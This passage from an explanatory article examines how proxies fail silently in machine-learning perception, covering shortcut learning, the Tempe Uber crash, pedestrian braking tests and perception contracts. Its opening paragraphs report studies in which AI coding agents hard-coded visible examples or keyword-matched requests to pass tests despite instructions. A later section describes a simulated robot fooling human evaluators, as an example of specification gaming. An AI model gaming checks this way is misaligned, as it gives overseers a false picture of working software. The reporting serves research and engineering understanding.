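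Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed after they disabled the library's resizing code. The request explicitly asked for reusable parts, and in some runs the instructions also warned the agent not to treat the tests as the goal. So the agents built something less general that passed the tests even though the objective was clearly stated. The problem was much more common with GPT-5.5, which accounted for five of the seven cases. There were only 18 runs of one task, so it is uncertain how far this difference would extend to other work.

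Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, tested a wider range of requests. Their benchmark has 25 tasks in which a coding agent builds or improves another AI agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. When the task is to build a new agent or add features to an existing one, the coding agent receives a written requirement and two example cases. Six hidden cases then test the finished agent, and they cover parts of the requirement that the examples don't.

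In 11 of the 50 attempts to build a new agent, the agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases by the end of development. These 11 agents averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases, and one had hard-coded its two examples, much as Codex hard-coded the position of the orange circle. In the tasks of improving an agent's performance, the builders fitted their work to the visible cases in 14 of 25 attempts. One builder, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, used keywords to match each request with prewritten instructions for the categories it had seen. This raised its score on the visible cases by 59.4 points and lowered its score on the hidden cases by 15.1.

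Unreliable software contributed to the low scores, along with overfitting. Wang and colleagues traced 270 runs of newly built agents on hidden cases and found that 58.1% failed basic validity checks, mostly because the agent crashed or ran out of time. The score of 9.9 therefore reflects these failures as well as a misunderstanding of the requirement. The builders in the main comparison were also older than the GPT-6 Astra model in the study by Luo and colleagues, so newer models may do better.

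Giving the builder more examples helped only up to a point. On the PDF task, the average score rose from 0 with no examples to 34.3 with two, then stayed about the same with four. On a task of making presentation slides, it rose from 4.2 to 33.5 with two examples and fell to 15.2 with four. Each average comes from only three attempts, so the fall could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the number of examples but not their variety, which would probably matter more for a ball detector.

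## When does a concrete proxy fail without anyone noticing?

A detector built from examples that lack variation will usually pass tests that lack the same variation. People noticed the weakness in the Claude team's detector because they were watching when the ball lay on the artificial grass. If the robot had been working alone, the team might have known only that it failed to retrieve some balls.

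A silent failure raises no error and doesn't show up in any test or score the builders look at. Such failures are more likely when the incidental feature the proxy relies on never varies in the data, when the tests are run under the same conditions the builder worked in, when a wrong output looks like a valid one, and when nobody observes the real outcome.

### What keeps a failure hidden

*Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System (PeCAS)* (2018) describes a system for detecting drowsy drivers whose eye detector failed to find the eyes of a person wearing glasses or sunglasses. Its developers blamed the training images, in which nobody wore either. Because every eye in the images was bare, they contained no evidence that this feature was incidental to the task.

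The link between feature and target doesn't have to be perfect. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) expresses this mathematically for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. T is the task that the instruction specifies, and Z is a visual cue that has nothing to do with it. A shortcut becomes possible when

I_train(T; Z) > 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The inequality means that the cue helps to predict the task in the training data, so a robot can do well there by following the cue and ignoring the instruction. Ordinary tests keep the same pairs of task and cue, and the robot passes them.

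Image recognition tests often have this weakness too. The test images often come from the same rooms, cameras and seasons as the training images. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the two sets often contain the same misleading correlations. Audits have repeatedly found accurate models relying on background textures, colour casts or watermarks. Such models keep scoring well until someone uses them where the correlation no longer holds.

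A wrong output is easy to miss when it has the right form. A box around a patch of grass is described by four numbers, just like a box around a ball. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) studies a similar problem in segmentation, where a model marks the pixels that belong to each object. When the usual context changes, a model may still outline an object neatly but mislabel it. Common scores based on overlap can fail to distinguish a bad outline from a wrong label. Missed objects are even harder to notice, because an empty list of detections is also the correct output for an empty room.

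Someone could still catch the error by comparing the output with the world. This was easy in Project Fetch because the ball was in plain sight, but it is harder with a safety system that acts only when a person has failed to. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian doesn't find out whether the car would have braked, so a car's emergency braking system could be unable to detect some pedestrians for years without the owner knowing.

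### Three hundred clean passes

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little a perfect test record can mean. Suppose a team tests its detector 300 times with the ball on bare floor, and the detector finds it every time. If the true failure rate on bare floor is p and the tests are independent, the probability of 300 passes in a row is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This probability is 5% when p is about 1%, and lower when p is higher. The team can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the detector fails on bare floor no more than about 1% of the time. (A handy approximation, the "rule of three", puts the limit at 3/n after n passes and no failures.)

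Now suppose that the ball is on grass in a fifth of real cases, and that the detector fails in 90% of those. The overall failure rate is

0.8 × p + 0.2 × 0.9

which is 18% if the detector never fails on bare floor, and 18.8% if it fails there 1% of the time. Another 2,700 passes on bare floor would lower the limit for bare floor to 0.1% but leave the overall rate at about 18%. Just two tests on grass would have had a 99% chance of producing at least one failure. Even a team that hadn't thought of grass could have found the problem by drawing its tests at random from real use, since 16 such tests would have had about a 96% chance of including a failure.

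Random sampling works less well when the difficult case is rare. If only 1% of real cases were on grass, the detector could score about 99% on a realistic test and still fail nine times out of ten on grass. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes the same pattern in learned models, which can have high average accuracy but unacceptably low accuracy on certain subgroups. A team that looks only at the average would probably accept the detector, even though the robot has to bring the ball to the grass.

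The 1% limit is optimistic if the 300 tests used one ball under one set of lamps. Such tests are not independent, and they reveal little about other balls or lighting, even on bare floor.

### Three causes and their repairs

How to fix an unnoticed failure depends on what caused it. The specification may itself contain the proxy, training may have produced a shortcut even though the specification was right, or the system may have found a way to exploit the proxy it was optimising.

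*HitoMi-Cam* (2025) describes a person detector that openly uses clothing as a proxy for a person. The detector ignores body shape and looks for the way clothing reflects different wavelengths of light. The paper reports that it may work less well on people who are wearing very little, or against backgrounds that reflect light as clothing does, and that mud, water and dust change how clothing reflects light, which is a serious limitation in disaster rescue. The developers had not tested it at night or indoors. More examples would not remove the dependence on clothing, so the developers would have to change the rule, add a second method or restrict where people use the detector. But because they have documented the proxy, a buyer can foresee many of the failures.

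A model can learn a shortcut that acts as a proxy even when nobody asked for one. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues described shortcut learning as reliance on superficial cues that fit the training data but fail when conditions change. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) repeats the well-known example of a model trained on cows in pastures, which may fail to recognise cows on beaches. The same paper links shortcuts to a "simplicity bias". The usual training method, which adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its errors, tends to favour simple features such as colour, texture and background over evidence that is harder to learn.

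*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem in systems that act. In one example, an agent was trained to visit coloured spheres in an order it had to discover. The reward was correct, giving points for the right sphere and taking them away for the wrong one. But an expert bot that always took the right route was present during training, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers substituted a bot that took a wrong route, the agent followed that one too and kept losing points.

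When Shah and colleagues instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it just got stuck. They use "goal misgeneralization" only for failures like the first, in which the system keeps its skills but uses them for something unintended. Such failures are probably harder to spot, since an agent moving smoothly from sphere to sphere looks as if it is succeeding.

In another of their examples, a language model picked up an incidental feature of its sample dialogues. They gave it ten dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, and in each one the model had to ask for exactly two unknown values. When they then asked for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" Under the written instructions, it should have answered once it knew all the values, but every sample dialogue had included at least one question.

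More varied training can remove a shortcut. In a simple game from the same study, an agent had to collect apples and could pick up shields against monsters. One version trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In longer games, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. A version trained on games of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps. This fix requires someone to know or guess which condition to vary.

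It is debatable whether the specification was correct in these cases. Shah and colleagues call a specification correct if the system received correct feedback during training. If the examples also count as part of the specification, it was incomplete, because all ten dialogues had two unknowns. Either way, rewording the request would not have been enough, because the instructions to the language model were already correct.

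The remaining cause arises when a system optimises the proxy. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. For example, in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, people judged a simulated robot's attempts to grasp an object. The robot learned to hover its empty hand in the camera's line of sight so that it looked like it was grasping the object. The proxy for a successful grasp was the evaluators' approval, and they could not judge depth from that angle. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

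A green-ball detector fails when something else green happens to appear, but a system that optimises a proxy searches for ways to score well, so it can make a rare mismatch common. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a better algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. Closing one loophole therefore doesn't guarantee that the system won't find another, and people have to keep checking the outcome by some means other than the score.

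The causes can also occur together. In a task with toy bricks, the designers wanted a red brick on top of a blue one and rewarded the agent for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent turned the red brick over instead of stacking it. The designers had written a poor proxy into the reward, and the agent's optimisation exposed it.

| Cause | Repair | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
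| The specification contains the proxy | Change the rule, or limit the conditions of use | More examples for a rule that still uses the proxy |
| Training produces a shortcut | Vary the incidental feature in the examples | A better-worded request with the same examples |
| The system exploits the proxy it optimises | Measure the outcome in a way that is harder to fool, and keep checking | Closing a single loophole |

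Either of the first two rows could apply to the green-ball case. If the team set a colour range by hand, it would have to replace that rule. If it trained a neural network on photographs of its one ball, it would need photographs of other balls and floors. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the software was exploiting a score.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber automated test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk, in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives an unusually detailed account of how the software interpreted its sensor data.

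The software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour. It never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the two paths above |
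| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 1.5 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The software predicted an object's path from its recent movement and from a typical goal for its class. It normally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would continue along that lane. Unknown objects had no goal and were treated as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either, although the software could predict that they would cross if it classified them consistently and tracked their movement. But whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded the object's past positions, so its class and lane in effect became a proxy for where it was going.

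The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed it not to brake hard during the first second of an emergency because the company was concerned about false alarms. After that second, the software could no longer avoid a crash within its braking limit, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when it hit the woman.

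All the conditions for a silent failure were present to some degree. "Vehicle in the next lane" is an ordinary output, and the system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. As in the Warsaw overrun, the equipment largely did what its designers had specified. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Those trips were weak evidence of how the software would handle someone crossing away from a crosswalk, because an attentive operator would have taken over before a crash could reveal the problem. On this trip, the operator was looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash.

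The people who trained Uber's operators had planned for jaywalkers, a case that the path-prediction software did not adequately cover. The NTSB found that "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", yet operators trained on a closed course with motorised dummies that simulated them. Operators also said that they routinely met jaywalkers while testing.

Uber gave the investigators its data and described the design, so we know how the software predicted paths. It is less clear why the software failed to classify the woman as a pedestrian. Its training examples might have contained few people pushing bicycles, but that is a guess, since Uber's specifications and training data are not public. The NTSB said the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, not the software. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate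 assessment of safety risks, its poor oversight of operators, and the woman's decision to cross there.

Uber's repair is consistent with the proxy having been part of the design. Uber changed the software so that crossing away from a crosswalk was a possible goal for pedestrians, and so that an object kept its history when its classification changed. It also removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The new software evidently also classified her better, so the simulation does not show how much of the improvement came from the new path prediction.

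### Reflective clothing and emergency braking

Investigators in the Tempe case could look inside the system, but outsiders who test ordinary cars can usually see only whether the cars brake. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three 2023 models for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body. At night, each car approached a crossing mannequin at 25 miles per hour. The researchers varied the street lighting and dressed the mannequin in black, white, a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. Such strips help human drivers recognise a moving person.

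The Subaru Forester hit the mannequin in 2% of its trials, the Honda CR-V in 84% and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. The table, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), shows the average speed reduction for the Honda and the Mazda with low beams. Lux measures illumination, and US authorities recommend 20 lux for crosswalks.

| Car | Street lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
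|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |

Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the strips. Without street lighting, the Honda did not slow for any outfit, so its zeros in those conditions are not evidence about the effect of clothing. The fairest comparison is at 20 lux, where adding strips to black clothing cut the Honda's speed reduction from 39% to zero and the Mazda's from 84% to zero. The Forester stopped completely in every trial except one with strips, in which it slowed by 82%, so strips do not defeat every system. There were only 167 trials, with at most three for each combination of car, direction, lighting and clothing,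 so some smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

The institute's standard test, whose mannequins wear black shirts and blue trousers, may help explain why such a weakness could persist. The CR-V had earned "advanced" on the institute's earlier night-time test, one level below the Forester's "superior". Kidd and Spivey warn that the standard requirements for mannequins "may encourage narrow design" of the algorithms. A manufacturer that tunes its system to pass has little reason to try other clothes, and the rating would not reveal a failure to detect people wearing them.

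The cause of the failures is unknown. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have made the mannequin look like separate segments instead of a whole person. They leave open whether the sensors or the algorithms were at fault. The manufacturers' specifications are not public, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether an engineer chose a proxy that the strips disrupted, training produced a shortcut, or the cameras performed poorly with bright reflections. The tests used strips on black clothes, but road workers usually wear them on bright orange or yellow.

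Later tests with more realistic workwear gave mixed results. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (American Automobile Association, 2025) compared a mannequin's standard clothes with a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material, of a kind road workers commonly wear. The high-visibility clothing did not worsen the systems' performance by day. The table shows how many of five night-time runs ended without a collision.

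| Car | Standard clothing | High-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 1 | 3 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 4 | 5 |

The Accord neither warned its driver nor braked in any of the five runs with high-visibility clothing, and hit the mannequin at full speed each time. A buyer who saw only the totals for all four cars would miss this and conclude that the clothing helps slightly, because the number of avoided collisions rose from 12 out of 20 to 13. Five runs per outfit are too few for certainty. If clothing made no difference to the Accord, the Accord's two avoided collisions would still both fall among the standard-clothing runs about 22% of the time. Chance is a less convincing explanation because the CR-V also failed to slow for a reflective jacket, though the two Hondas may not share the same system.

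### Where a proxy can last

A proxy can stay reliable for years if someone controls the setting. For example, a factory camera might count green bottle caps on a grey conveyor belt by looking for green pixels. This can work if the lamps never change, nothing else green reaches the belt, and workers at the end of the line notice any bottle without a cap. A detector that recognised caps of every colour would take longer to build and might be no more accurate. But the count could become wrong if someone who doesn't know the camera relies on colour orders a green belt.

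*Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes an orchard robot that uses a real proxy of this kind. The robot detects people by the reflective strips on their high-visibility vests, which return a strong signal to its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser beams. The Honda and the Mazda failed to respond to this same material. Nothing else in the orchard data triggered a false alarm.

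The developers could also calculate where the proxy stops working. Lidar beams spread apart with distance, so a narrow strip can eventually fall between two of them. For a strip of width w and an angle α between neighbouring beams, they put the maximum distance for guaranteed detection at approximately

r = w / (2 tan(α/2))

For strips five centimetres wide, the formula gives a range of about 3.6 metres, and the detection rate did fall beyond that distance in the tests. Strips twice as wide would double the range. The formula applies only to people wearing the vests, so the orchard's manager would have to make sure everyone near the robot wears one, or give the robot another way to detect people.

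## Which level should a detector's requirement be written at?

An orchard manager can hand out reflective vests, so an orchard robot can safely treat reflective strips as people. Nobody controls what people wear on a public road, so a car's detector needs a requirement that doesn't depend on clothing. The table shows how the ball-fetching robot's requirement could be written at six different levels.

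| Level | Sample requirement | Best case | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance rule | Report the largest green patch in the image | Someone controls the lamps, the floor and the objects on it | It fails when the surroundings look like the target |
| Named category | Report every ball | People agree on the category and have labelled many examples | Someone has to decide the borderline cases |
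| Anything in the path | Report anything taller than five centimetres in front of the robot | The robot only has to avoid collisions | It causes false alarms and does not identify the ball |
| Parity with human sight | Find the ball in any image in which a person can | People do the task well by eye | It requires experiments with people |
| Accuracy the system needs | Locate the ball closely enough for the robot to reach it | Engineers can model the whole system | A new controller needs a new calculation |
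| Broad purpose | Find whatever the operator asks for | Targets change often and the operator can correct mistakes | There is no fixed pass mark |

These levels are alternatives, like the branches of an OR-refinement, but a team can also combine some of them. "Report every ball" defines the target without specifying how reliably the detector must find it, so the team can add a standard of reliability based on human sight or on the needs of the system. Parity with human sight has to be combined with a target, since it only sets how reliable the detector must be.

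### Defining "pedestrian"

A named category is convenient because the client, the programmer and the annotators already share the word, but it is hard to apply. *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* (Rahimi, 2019) gives "pedestrian" as an example of a concept that is hard to specify. A requirement that a car locate pedestrians to within half a metre would define how accurate the position must be, but not who counts as a pedestrian.

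Barzamini, Shahzad and colleagues (2021) explain in *A multi-level semantic web for hard-to-specify domain concept, Pedestrian* why "pedestrian" is hard to define. Pedestrians look very different from one another because of their clothes and the things they carry. The concept is also social, so who people count as a pedestrian depends on their experience. The researchers ask whether someone riding a bicycle, carrying one or standing on one is a pedestrian.

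Annotators need labelling rules for such cases before they start work. For someone pushing a bicycle, the rules must specify whether to use one label or two, whether the person's box includes the bicycle, and when a cyclist who is getting off becomes a pedestrian. The case matters in practice because the software in the Tempe crash never settled on a class for a woman pushing a bicycle.

Even the size of the box can change a detector's score. Suppose that, seen from the side, the person is 0.6 metres wide, the bicycle is 1.8 metres long and the person stands within its length. A box around the person alone then covers a third of an equally tall box around both, which gives an intersection over union of 0.33. Under the common threshold of 0.5, a detector that drew a perfect box around the person would be scored as having made one miss and one false alarm, because the annotators had included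 the bicycle.

Barzamini and colleagues looked for overlooked kinds of pedestrian by searching books, dictionaries and other text for words associated with "pedestrian". They collected 1,207 different words, kept those closest in meaning, and arranged them in a network of concepts and relations. "Wheelchair" was closely related to "pedestrian", but wheelchairs were missing from four of the five image datasets they checked. They added 608 photographs of people in wheelchairs to the training data of a YOLO detector. On 106 new photographs, the detector's precision rose from 0.15 to 0.76 and its recall from 0.87 to 0.94.

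The original detector already found most of the wheelchair users, so the main gain was in precision. Some of that gain may come from learning the test's labelling convention, in which the correct box encloses both the person and the wheelchair. Searching text also finds only the cases people write about.

Such work can produce a longer but more testable requirement. Berry, in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, quotes one from Rahimi and colleagues that requires the detector to detect "pedestrians on foot, on a scooter and on a wheelchair". A tester can check each item. Berry finds it unclear how Rahimi and colleagues derive such a list, and this one does not settle the case of the person pushing a bicycle.

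A requirement can also allow an object's label to change, provided the detector still reports somebody in about the same place. *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems* gives an example in which an object classified as a cyclist must keep that class for the next five frames. A relaxed version also accepts a pedestrian detected within 40 pixels of where the cyclist was.

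### Anything in the path

If a system only has to avoid hitting things, it may not need to categorize them. Seshia, a computer scientist who works on verifying AI systems, gives an example of such a goal: brake when an obstacle is near, to keep a minimum safe distance. This goal covers the person with the bicycle, a fallen tree and objects that nobody thought to list.

The software may be less general than the goal. The perception component in Seshia's example consists of neural networks trained on labelled photographs and road scenes. Such networks recognise the categories in their training data, so they could miss an unfamiliar obstacle that the goal covers. A depth sensor comes closer to the goal because it can detect an object without identifying it.

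Without categories, however, a car might brake for a drifting plastic bag. It would also have less basis for predicting what an object will do next, since a child and a bollard can be the same height. The ball-fetching robot also has to walk up to one particular object and avoid the others. A rule about obstacles could keep it from bumping into chairs, but the robot would still need another way to pick out the ball.

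### What a person could see

People can recognise a car through rain or in a slightly blurred photograph, so it seems reasonable to expect the same of a detector. In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020) turned this expectation into a three-part form of requirement: a mathematically defined change to the image, the range over which the detector must cope with it, and the effect it should have on each output. For instance, if the image shifts ten pixels to the left, the detector's box should shift with it and the label should stay the same.

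One test of this requirement used a street scene and a formula that predicts whether people can see a change. According to the formula, random noise was invisible up to a variance of 0.067, but noise with a variance of only 0.001 made the detector YOLO v4 mistake a sign for a traffic light and find a car it had previously missed. This single image shows that the detector broke the requirement, but not how often it would.

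Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, then measured what people actually tolerate, with about 2,000 participants. They first needed a common scale for different kinds of change, such as blur and frost. They defined the visual change Δᵥ as 0 if people cannot see the change or if it improves the image. Otherwise,

Δᵥ = 1 − VIF

where VIF, or visual information fidelity, is an established estimate of how much of the original's visual information remains. A value close to 1 therefore means that little is left.

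Participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and said whether it contained a car. The researchers tested eight kinds of change, with 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each. Five people judged each image, for a total of 80,000 judgements, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. The researchers then grouped the images by Δᵥ and looked for the point where people began to do significantly worse. For frost, accuracy held up to a Δᵥ of 0.84, and answers stayed consistent with those given for the originals up to 0.91.

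These thresholds give two requirements for a model:

- For images with Δᵥ up to 0.84, the model must be at least as accurate as it is on the originals.
- For images with Δᵥ up to 0.91, the model must keep its original answer at least as often as it does when the change is tiny.

Only the first requires correct labels, so a team can check the second on unlabelled images from the place where it will use the system.

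None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but the drop in accuracy was sometimes small. With added noise, the accuracy of one standard model, ResNet50, fell only from 99.53% to 99.08%. The rule for passing also adds a margin for sampling error, here about one percentage point, so ResNet50 would have needed an accuracy of over 100% on the noisy images to pass. Some other drops were substantial. The accuracy of a model trained on small, low-resolution images fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed.

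Testing the second requirement also revealed a weakness that measuring accuracy did not. One model ranked second of seven on an existing benchmark of compressed images, but last at giving the same answers after images were compressed as before.

The thresholds apply only to one task and one kind of image. For the low-resolution images, people tolerated frost only up to 0.61. A team could reuse the results for new photographs of the same kind but would have to repeat the experiment for balls in a warehouse.

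This approach would have caught only part of the green-ball problem. One of the eight changes shifts the colours of the whole image, which could have exposed the reliance on colour, because a person still recognises a ball that has turned bluish but a rule based on hue may not. But changing an image's colours, contrast or sharpness does not move the ball from concrete onto grass or replace it with a red one. In 2020, Hu and colleagues left changes to the scene itself, such as different clothes on a pedestrian, as an open question.

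Human sight can also be too low a standard. Drivers often fail to see people in dark clothes at night, though a thermal camera might detect them easily.

### What the system needs

The same detector can be good enough for one system and dangerous in another. Berry imagines software that searches 1,000 images, of which 200 contain a stop sign. It returns 400 images, including 190 of the 200, so its recall is 95% and its precision is 47.5%. This is useful to someone gathering training data, because they have 60% fewer images to look through and can throw out the wrong ones. In a driverless car, nobody has time to check, and a detector whose detections are wrong more than half the time would cause needless stops and perhaps rear-end collisions. Berry concludes that a requirement must include the context that makes a score acceptable.

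For a car, that context includes where the pedestrian is. Ordinary scores count a missed pedestrian 100 metres away the same as one 10 metres ahead. Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues (2021), in *From Evaluation to Verification*, proposed a measure that takes distance into account. They trained a network on images from a driving simulator and tested it on 1,196 pedestrians between 2 and 120 metres away. They compared the pixels it marked as a pedestrian with the correct ones, and found that the overlap fell roughly in a straight line with distance. Their measure is the greatest distance within which the network finds every pedestrian in the test:

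dIoU(δ) = the largest d such that every pedestrian within d has an intersection over union of at least δ

The result was 33 metres for an overlap of 0.5 and 54 metres for an overlap of 0.15. A single bad miss at close range would sharply reduce either figure but barely affect an average.

A calculation with invented braking figures shows how to use the result. A car travelling at speed v, with a reaction time t and a braking deceleration a, needs a distance of

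d = vt + v²/(2a)

to stop. If the system takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 26 metres at 54 kilometres per hour and 43 metres at 72. The network's 33 metres is therefore enough at the lower speed. At the higher speed, the network passes if an overlap of 0.15 counts as finding someone and fails if the threshold is 0.5. The highest speed at which the car could stop in time is about 81 kilometres per hour under the loose threshold and 62 under the strict one.

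The choice of overlap threshold therefore changes the result by almost 20 kilometres per hour, but the stopping formula provides no basis for choosing between the two. The car needs to detect that someone is there and how far away they are, which a neat outline doesn't guarantee. The images were simulated daytime scenes in constant weather, so the distances would probably be different on a real road at night.

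Distance is only a rough guide to danger. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* that missing a nearby person on the pavement may not matter, while missing one in the car's path could be catastrophic. Lyssenko and colleagues planned to include speed, direction and time to collision as well. They also describe another group's approach, which counts an error only if it changes what the car plans to do. This is closer to what matters, but engineers need the planning software as well as the detector to use it.

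### How wrong perception may be

The stopping example also shows how accurate a distance estimate has to be. Suppose the car brakes when it estimates a pedestrian is 30 metres away. At 54 kilometres per hour it needs 26.25 metres to stop, so the estimate can safely be up to 3.75 metres too long. If the estimate is too short, the car just brakes early. At 36 kilometres per hour it needs only 13.3 metres, so the estimate could be almost 17 metres too long. Requiring half-metre accuracy everywhere would be much stricter than this controller needs.

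A perception contract generalises this reasoning. Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares using one to driving with an unreliable speedometer. A driver who knows the speedometer is never wrong by more than 5 miles per hour can avoid speeding by keeping the reading 5 below the limit.

Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, start with a controller that is provably safe when perception is perfect. The proof relies on an invariant, a condition that stays true at every step and ensures safety. The contract is a set C of pairs (x, x̂), where x is the true state and x̂ is the estimate, such that

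(x, x̂) ∈ C ⇒ a controller that acts on x̂ in state x preserves the invariant

The system remains safe if every estimate satisfies the contract. The error the contract permits depends on the situation. For example, a car in the middle of its lane and pointing straight ahead can tolerate a larger error than one at the edge.

This divides the safety argument into two parts. Engineers can prove that the system is safe if perception meets the contract, assuming that their model of the vehicle and its surroundings is sound. They have to test whether perception meets the contract rather than prove it, because nobody can formally describe every image that a camera might produce in a given situation.

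Astorga and colleagues wrote software that learns contracts from examples, and tested it on simulations of a lane-following vehicle and a farm robot that follows crop rows. For the vehicle, they used 24,144 images with known positions and divided the possible positions into regions. On new simulated drives, the best-performing type of contract correctly classified estimates as safe or unsafe about 99.9% of the time in regions where all the training estimates had been safe, and about 89% of the time in the other regions.

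A contract can also reveal a danger that has not yet caused any harm. In one image, the vehicle was in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road, but its software detected only two lanes and placed it in the left one. At low speed the mistake did not break the invariant, but it still violated the contract because it would break the invariant at a higher speed.

The invariant must allow for small errors. Astorga and colleagues first required the vehicle always to move towards the centre of the lane. When the vehicle was almost there, a tiny error could put the centre on the wrong side of it and violate the rule, although the vehicle was in no danger. Relaxing the rule near the centre let them find contracts for more regions. The contracts are hard to read because they compare sums of distances and angles with numerical thresholds, and the researchers doubt that people could write them by hand.

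Later work uses contracts while the vehicle is driving. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) trained a network to work backwards from each estimate to a set of true states that could have produced it. The controller then acts on the riskiest state in the set. They tested this in 54 simulated driving scenarios, all of which were safe with perfect perception. With ordinary perception, the vehicle crashed or left its lane in 45, all in bad weather. The correction made 33 of these safe, and the vehicle took 2.8% longer on average to finish. In the other 12, the true state sometimes fell outside the predicted set, so the safety guarantee did not apply.

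For the ball-fetching robot, a contract could specify how far the estimated position may be from the real one, without mentioning colour. A detector that merged the ball with the grass and placed it too close would break the contract, but someone would still have to test it on grass to find out. Recent methods help by searching for the conditions in which a contract fails. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) identified a low sun as a possible danger for aircraft that land by camera. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a related type of contract to find the range of conditions in which a system remains stable, so nobody has to guess this operational design domain beforehand.

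### From a safety target to a test score

Shahbeigi and colleagues derive more familiar scores from a system's goal, using the example of a car that keeps itself in the centre of a motorway lane. The top requirement is to stay within the safe area, with a probability of failure below 10⁻⁸ per hour. They calculate from the widths of the lane and the car that the error in the car's estimated sideways position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames. They translate this into requirements for the lane detector, including a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995.

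This makes it possible to ask why the recall has to be 0.910, but the chain also involves judgement. One conservative calculation gave a minimum accuracy of 0.973, but the researchers settled on 0.889 after considering test results and the system's other safeguards.

An average score also gives little information about how long failures last. A detector with a recall of 0.91 might miss an occasional frame, which the tracking software can bridge, or miss every frame while the ball is on the grass. Shahbeigi and colleagues argue that developers cannot use probabilities to deal with a failure that the same input always triggers, so they must eliminate it. Green grass would be such an input for a detector that looks for green.

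### The case for a concrete requirement

The broadest option is to pass the operator's request to a vision-language model and let it work out what to look for. This suits targets that change from hour to hour, because nobody has to collect examples or write a new rule. It is less suitable when the team needs evidence that the system works. Human thresholds depend on a fixed visual task, and a perception contract depends on a fixed controller, so neither provides a pass mark for "whatever the operator wants".

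Even a narrower goal may be hard to test. Berry argues that "Return only images that contain stop signs, as well as a human would" can serve as a requirement in Zave and Jackson's sense. Developers still need measures, thresholds and context to tell whether they have met it. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues) likewise calls for explicit and concrete safety requirements. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Methods to Write Requirements for Machine Learning Components* (2023) notes that these are not easy to write, because developers seldom know in advance what a learned component will output.

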